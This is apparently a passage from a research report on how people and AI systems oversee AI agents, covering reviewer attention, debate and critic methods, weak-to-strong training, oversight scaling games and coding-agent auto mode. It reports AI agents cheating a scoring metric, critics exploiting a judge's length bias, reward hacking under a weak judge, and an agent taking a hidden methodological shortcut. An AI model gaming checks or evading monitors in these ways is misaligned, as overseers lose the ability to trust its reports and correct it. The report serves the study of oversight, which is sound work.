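Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson, that recruiters would have done better to pay even less attention. Those given the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time because they overrode good advice. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 85% of the time. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters were told that one AI had performed "very well" and the other just "well", which might have affected how they used them.

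Dell'Acqua's theory helps explain the disagreement. It assumes that a person who makes an effort always gets the right answer, so anything that discourages effort does harm. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, less often than either of the imperfect AIs, so their full attention helped much less than the theory assumes. An engineer who can reliably spot a bad refund fix is closer to the person in the theory.

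### The evidence for removing people

Collins's criticism applies well beyond recruitment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

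| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

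AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better one alone. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. But when the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

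This is the strongest evidence for removing people from some decisions. As AI improves, more tasks become like the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final say makes the result worse. A company that pays for a reviewer on such a task as a precaution may get more mistakes as a result.

Pairs of people and AI models did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing among fixed options, although the gain over the better partner working alone could be due to chance. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. A doctor who is less accurate than an AI can therefore still improve the group's diagnosis.

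The meta-analysis is weak evidence about rare disasters, because most of the experiments scored overall accuracy and counted every mistake equally. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Of these, 99 cost $10 each and one costs $100,000, for a total of $100,990. If a person with the final say triples the number of small errors to 297 but has a 50% chance of catching the large one, the expected loss still falls to $52,970. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason in work such as reading medical scans or setting bail.

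An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably not include that one large error, so it would show only that the person had made the results worse. However, the 50% chance in the example is an assumption, and research on vigilance gives reasons to doubt it. The best argument for keeping a person involved depends on the person noticing rare errors, which people do badly.

The results also don't cover deliberate misconduct by an AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting an AI's input, which is very different from overseeing an agent that can act on its own, hide a mistake or tamper with a test. If an agent sabotaged one job in 10,000 and did the rest perfectly, its average accuracy would be 99.99%, and by that measure any human interference would look harmful.

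### Losing the skill to check

Even when a company keeps a person involved, that person may get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate tasks get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning their conclusions, the skills they need to judge the agent's work. Beginners may never learn those skills.

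In an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, a hypothetical lawyer spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may still notice a badly worded clause but get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This loss is easy to overlook because the lawyer approves as many contracts as before.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the damage could spread to the AI. Developers often train models on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour confident, skimmable answers, which are harder to review properly. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human-like judgments made wrong answers more convincing, which shows that part of this loop can happen.

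The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than that for lapses of attention. Mitchell and colleagues' paper argues from earlier research, without a new experiment. Some of its support comes from developers' accounts of their own work and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, a task quite different from supervising an agent. People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents may improve too quickly for people to adapt.

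### Keeping reviewers effective

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few of them on people supervising agents.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Show the AI's confidence or explain its answer | Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on how well pairs did |
| Decide in advance which parts the person and the AI will do | Three experiments, with an average gain that could be due to chance |
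| Plant errors and pay for catching them | Yin and colleagues' proof, and experiments in which it gave a better balance of cost and error than standard methods |
| Use AI with predictable weaknesses and check those | Follows from Bastani and Cachon's theory |
| Take breaks, rotate jobs and regularly work without AI | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test it |

Targeted checks are attractive because they raise the error rate that the reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are faulty, and eight of those are among 100 items that the company can identify in advance as difficult. The reviewer inspects 100 items with an error rate of 8% instead of 1,000 with a rate of 1%. In the $1 example, the necessary bonus falls from $100 to $12.50. The other two faults go unchecked, so this works best when errors in the easy items do little harm. It fails if the agent's worst mistakes occur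 in items that nobody expected to be difficult.

Planted errors can measure attention even if the company pays no bonus. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer who disagrees with an agent less often may have stopped paying attention, even though the agent might seem to have improved. Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations. The online shop could add 50 known faults to copies of the agent's refund fixes. If the engineer catches 30, the detection rate for similar faults is about 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 72%. If the rate drops over time, the company can give the engineer a break or retraining. However, the engineer may resent the surveillance and may get better only at finding the kinds of faults the company plants.

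Other remedies concern what the reviewer looks at. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They describe three practices: auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering, which means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. They did not compare laboratories with and without these practices, so the study can't show how well each one works.

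In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly was typical, so the agent's figures were close enough to pass. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had reached it.

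Audits like this are slow. Passi and Singh cite a case where five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Steering can reduce the need for audits, but it also takes work. When the laboratory's scientists gave an agent detailed instructions, they were doing much of the thinking themselves. With sparse instructions, the agent did slightly worse and had more freedom to choose a bad method.

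The lead researcher monitored the agent with a quick check based on how flies walk. A fly's left and right front legs move alternately, so in a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong, and the researcher can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log. But some errors leave the plot looking normal. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks this will attach every label to the wrong frame.

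## Using AI systems to supervise other AI systems

A second AI model could check the frame numbering in every fly video, or read the five agents' 7,230 words in seconds, without getting tired or out of practice. People who want less human supervision often argue this when others doubt human reviewers. Models that check work improve along with the models they check, so people could do less of the checking while total oversight grew. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, often with AI help.

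Cheap AI reviewers could make it worthwhile for the online shop to check every refund fix. The engineer's $20 review stopped being worthwhile when the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%. If a model can review a fix for 10 cents and catches half of the harmful errors, each review prevents an average loss of $5. The shop should then have the model, instead of the engineer, review all 100,000 fixes, spending $10,000 to prevent about $500,000 of losses. But this assumes a detection rate of one half, and it is hard to know what rate to expect when the overseer is weaker than the system it checks.

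### AI critics

A critic is a model that receives a task and another model's work, and lists the flaws it finds. A person reads these criticisms alongside the work, checks whether each one is real, and accepts or rejects the work. This helps because confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding it, but it doesn't protect the person against flaws that the critic doesn't mention.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two early studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws, one in summaries (2022) and one in code written by models (2024), though critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, the critic in the 2024 study, outperformed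 individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Elasky and colleagues replaced the person with an AI judge. A strong model answered a coding or logic problem, a copy of that model criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They tried five pairings of strong and weak models. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, adding the critic made no difference.

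The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic did not help. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

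### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two copies of a strong model take opposite sides of a question. Each writes an argument, reads the other's, and replies, for a fixed number of rounds. A weaker judge, a person or a model, then reads the transcript and picks a side. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. Debate is meant to help the judge reach right answers it couldn't work out alone, on the assumption that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

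Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the mixed results of the first debate experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about long passages. Later debates did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An engineer reviewing code is usually in this last position, able to see all the code but not to understand it well enough.

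Carro and colleagues tested debates without hidden texts, on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, then had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over a specific claim. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. People who instead questioned a single model arguing for one answer did not improve. The gain from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

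Debate was less reliable with AI judges. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). In most settings, debate did not help AI judges nearly as much as it helped people. A company that adopts debate to remove people from the process would therefore be using it where the evidence for it is weakest.

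Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions, and its verdicts were used as the reward. Without debate, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then had a copy of the model criticise each solution. The critic's reward was $1-r$, where $r$ was the solver's reward, so the critic gained when it persuaded the judge to reject a solution.

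| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

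The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the judge being fooled unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

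The best arrangement also depends on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Critics and debate help an overseer judge better. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the overseer will make mistakes, and tries to stop a strong model from learning them. Researchers first train a small model, the teacher, to do a task as well as it can. The teacher then labels new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they compare the student with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. The usual score is the share of the performance gap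 recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the score is 0.5. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for a future AI system that is better than people at the task.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a method that trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes their main result, that a GPT-4-level model taught only by a GPT-2-level model could recover a substantial fraction of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve with correct labels. A student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a great deal from its earlier training. The labels mostly show it which task to do, and it doesn't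 have to copy the teacher's random errors.

A teacher's systematic errors are harder for the student to overcome. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the teacher's bias. If people consistently approve a certain kind of convincing wrong answer, a stronger AI trained on their judgments may learn to produce it.

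The highest scores so far come from AI agents that Anthropic assigned to the problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which it had not been developed for. The method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system.

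Capable models can speed up research on oversight, at least where an answer key gives them a clear score to improve. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 matters more for deciding how far to trust the method now, although Anthropic tested only one idea in that trial and suspects it could have tested that idea better.

### How success depends on the gap in ability

If overseers and the systems they oversee both improve, whether oversight gets easier depends on which gains more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

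$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Evenly matched players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight task, which is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues model the relation between the two as a line with a floor and a ceiling:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

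Here $g$ is general ability and $\alpha$ is how much skill each extra point of $g$ adds. Below $g_1$ a player can't do the task at all, as a toddler can't play chess. Above $g_2$ more ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. An overseer that has reached $g_2$ gains nothing from an upgrade, while its opponent may still be improving.

The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The researchers used results for many pairs of models to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size.

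| Oversight task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the deceiver in Mafia, a party game | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other three games, but a judge who picks sides at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates fall further against stronger systems, and in debate they approach 50%.

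In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With code, general ability helped the side hiding flaws more than the side looking for them. The argument that overseers also improve as models become more capable is therefore fairly strong for debate and weak for hidden flaws in code, at least in these experiments. The games were simple, and the models tried to defeat oversight only because they were instructed to, so the percentages do not predict results for real systems.

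### When a chain of overseers helps

When a model is much more capable than the one a developer trusts to supervise it, the developer could build up to it through intermediate models. The trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes trusted and checks the next. Each check is easier than having the first model check the strongest one directly, but the method works only if every check succeeds.

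Suppose the total gap is $\Delta$, the chain has $n$ steps, and an overseer would have an advantage of $a$ rating points over an opponent of equal general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side, Engels and colleagues' model gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds as

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - a)/400}}\right)^n$$

The table applies this to a gap of 800 points.

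| Steps | Gap at each step | Success if $a = 400$ | Success if $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | 0.03% |

When the task favours the overseer, a chain of four oversight steps works much better than a single step, but with eight steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller capability gaps between the models at each step. When the task doesn't favour the overseer, each added step makes oversight less likely to succeed, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best.

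Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. If the models in the chain tend to miss the same kind of fault, a fault that gets past one overseer will probably get past the next.

### Errors that models share

There is good evidence that models do miss the same things. To measure it, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier formula for how far two models' mistakes overlap:

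$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

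They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A company that upgrades its agent and its AI reviewer together may therefore see both the error rate $p$ and the detection rate $d$ fall.

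Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families of models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge did almost as well as the whole panel.

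Newer models are more accurate but share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. If two reviewers of refund code each missed 8% of faults independently, both would miss only 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would miss about 5%, so the second reviewer would catch fewer than half of the faults the first missed.

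Hossain and colleagues found that including weaker models made the panel's votes more independent, but a majority vote of the three strong judges was still the most accurate on that test, at 93.3%. Shared errors should lower expectations for a panel of strong models, but they don't justify replacing it with a panel of weak ones.

### What judges already believe

Human judges have a related tendency to favour what they already believe, including the belief that a capable model is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each person could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four questions.

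People who worked with the model were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its answer. On average, the probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. This probability rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't trusting the model blindly.

Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were better at resisting its wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

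Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people working alone and the model alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so a method that works with today's model may stop working with its successor.

### Who checks the overseer

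Some coding tools already let one model approve another's routine actions, so there needs to be a way to tell if the approving model has stopped checking them properly. Reading a sample of its approvals is a weak test when faults are rare, because the sample may well contain none. Planting known faults works better, as it does with human reviewers, but only for the kinds of faults planted.

An AI overseer can also game the measure used to judge it. In Anthropic's study, some of the Claude agents working on a method of oversight cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that limiting how often the agents could submit work for scoring suppressed the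 cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need tests they can't tamper with, and people who inspect both their results and their methods. The people here did far less work than if they had run the experiments themselves, but they needed enough expertise to see that a high score was worthless.

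### Combining people and AI

If people and models make different mistakes, a company may do better to divide the checking between them than to rely on only one. Jain and colleagues tried this with raters who marked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. When its confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

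| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People had to judge only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of those, and people were right on 71.3%. This is the best example so far of oversight improving while people do less work, and it succeeded because the AI's confidence was a good predictor of where it would fail.

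When the AI showed raters its reasoning and verdict, they followed it too readily and did worse on the sentences it had got wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. After the raters had more practice, however, this evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

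Later studies found it harder to get the same gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an improvement of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The AI was right on 65.3% of items and groups of three people on 62.5%. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%. The methods Shi and colleagues tested did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

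AI help also made people worse at checking AI. On questions that one model got wrong, groups who saw its suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted groups, though other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. A company that wants people to catch what its models miss should probably have them judge some of the work before they see any model's assessment of it.

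A person's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60). A person can therefore catch some errors that another model would miss, even if the person is no more accurate. Jain and colleagues give two more reasons to keep people involved: only people can settle what people want in a new situation, and an AI rater might one day sabotage the rating.

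### Whether current methods will last

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews and a review of research. It concludes that existing oversight techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems", and that developers can still benefit from applying them more widely. But these techniques rely on features of current models that developers did not design to be permanent, such as reasoning in text that people can read, and newer techniques are not yet ready to replace them. AISI recommends that developers measure these features routinely, since otherwise they could lose some oversight without noticing. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of new models, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are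 weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

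## How much autonomy models are given, in practice and under the rules

AISI thinks developers could apply today's oversight techniques more widely, but users have been giving up one of the simplest, approving an agent's actions one at a time. The best records of this come from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could switch this off.

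### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers timed Claude Code's turns, each of which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. They also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified them.

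| Measure | New users, or earlier date | Experienced users, or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Time that only one turn in 1,000 outlasts | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

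Experienced users auto-approve more of an agent's actions but also interrupt it more often, which suggests that they supervise differently. New users see each request and can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore doubts that experienced users are abandoning oversight, and argues that what matters is whether they are in a position to intervene.

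More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more errors. Users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

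The longest turns grew steadily. If capability alone determined autonomy, they should have jumped with each new model release. Anthropic suggests that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product itself improved. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models were no less capable. The number of users had doubled, and some people had probably returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

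Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. It acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

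Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Overman and Bayati's assistant learned to ask at points its designers had marked as risky. Nobody had marked such points in the Claude Code sessions, so Claude may have asked many unnecessary questions and failed to ask some important ones.

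Among the agents that customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Still, the pattern is worrying if the complex tasks are also the ones where a mistake does the most damage. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample.

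Inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell by 39% while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as the argument for less supervision predicts. However, the total number of interventions did not fall if staff ran at least 64% more sessions.

These figures can't show whether the looser supervision was safe. That would require data on how many harmful actions the agents took and how many of those actions users stopped. The record of approvals and interruptions could look the same whether an agent rarely makes errors or its user rarely notices them. Users who had a bad experience may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied people in the experienced group.

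Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, have also been giving it longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 70.2% of individual users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one for work that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times from transcripts.

### Replacing the approval request

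Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about a single command, though the high approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

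Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another AI model make these decisions. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval, because reading changes nothing and users can review and undo the edits. The model runs a quick check on everything else, such as commands and web requests. If the check flags an action, the model examines it more carefully before deciding whether to block it. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

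Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test set | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from its staff's ordinary use | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits.

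Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who had been bypassing all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. To find out how carefully people review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

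The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer protecting a live payment system might do better, but would have to do much better to match auto mode.

Suppose that at the online shop, one command in 10,000 would cause $10,000 of damage, or an average of $1 per command. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands prevents an average of 14 cents of loss per command reviewed. Ten seconds of attention from an engineer who earns $60 an hour costs 17 cents, so asking the engineer to review a command costs more than it saves. A model that catches 89% prevents 89 cents of loss per command and takes none of the engineer's time.

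The gain in safety could disappear if people respond by running more agents. The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, so if a company switched to auto mode and ran almost eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, although this doesn't mean it runs nine times as many commands.

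Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. The company has a commercial interest in this change, since business teams that use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

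### Work that people no longer follow

AI developers give agents more autonomy than most of their customers do. OpenAI estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention, and the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is part of a rapid rise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the earlier figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
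|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of coding tasks for inference. If researchers gave an agent equal numbers of each, it would succeed 52% of the time. If they learned to give it four checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agent. Choosing tasks this way would still be a sensible way to reduce supervision, but the reduction would come from people's knowledge of the agent's weaknesses.

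People were still closely involved in the longer tasks earlier in the year. OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. It also said that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The amount of work to supervise has grown quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's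 own ratings.

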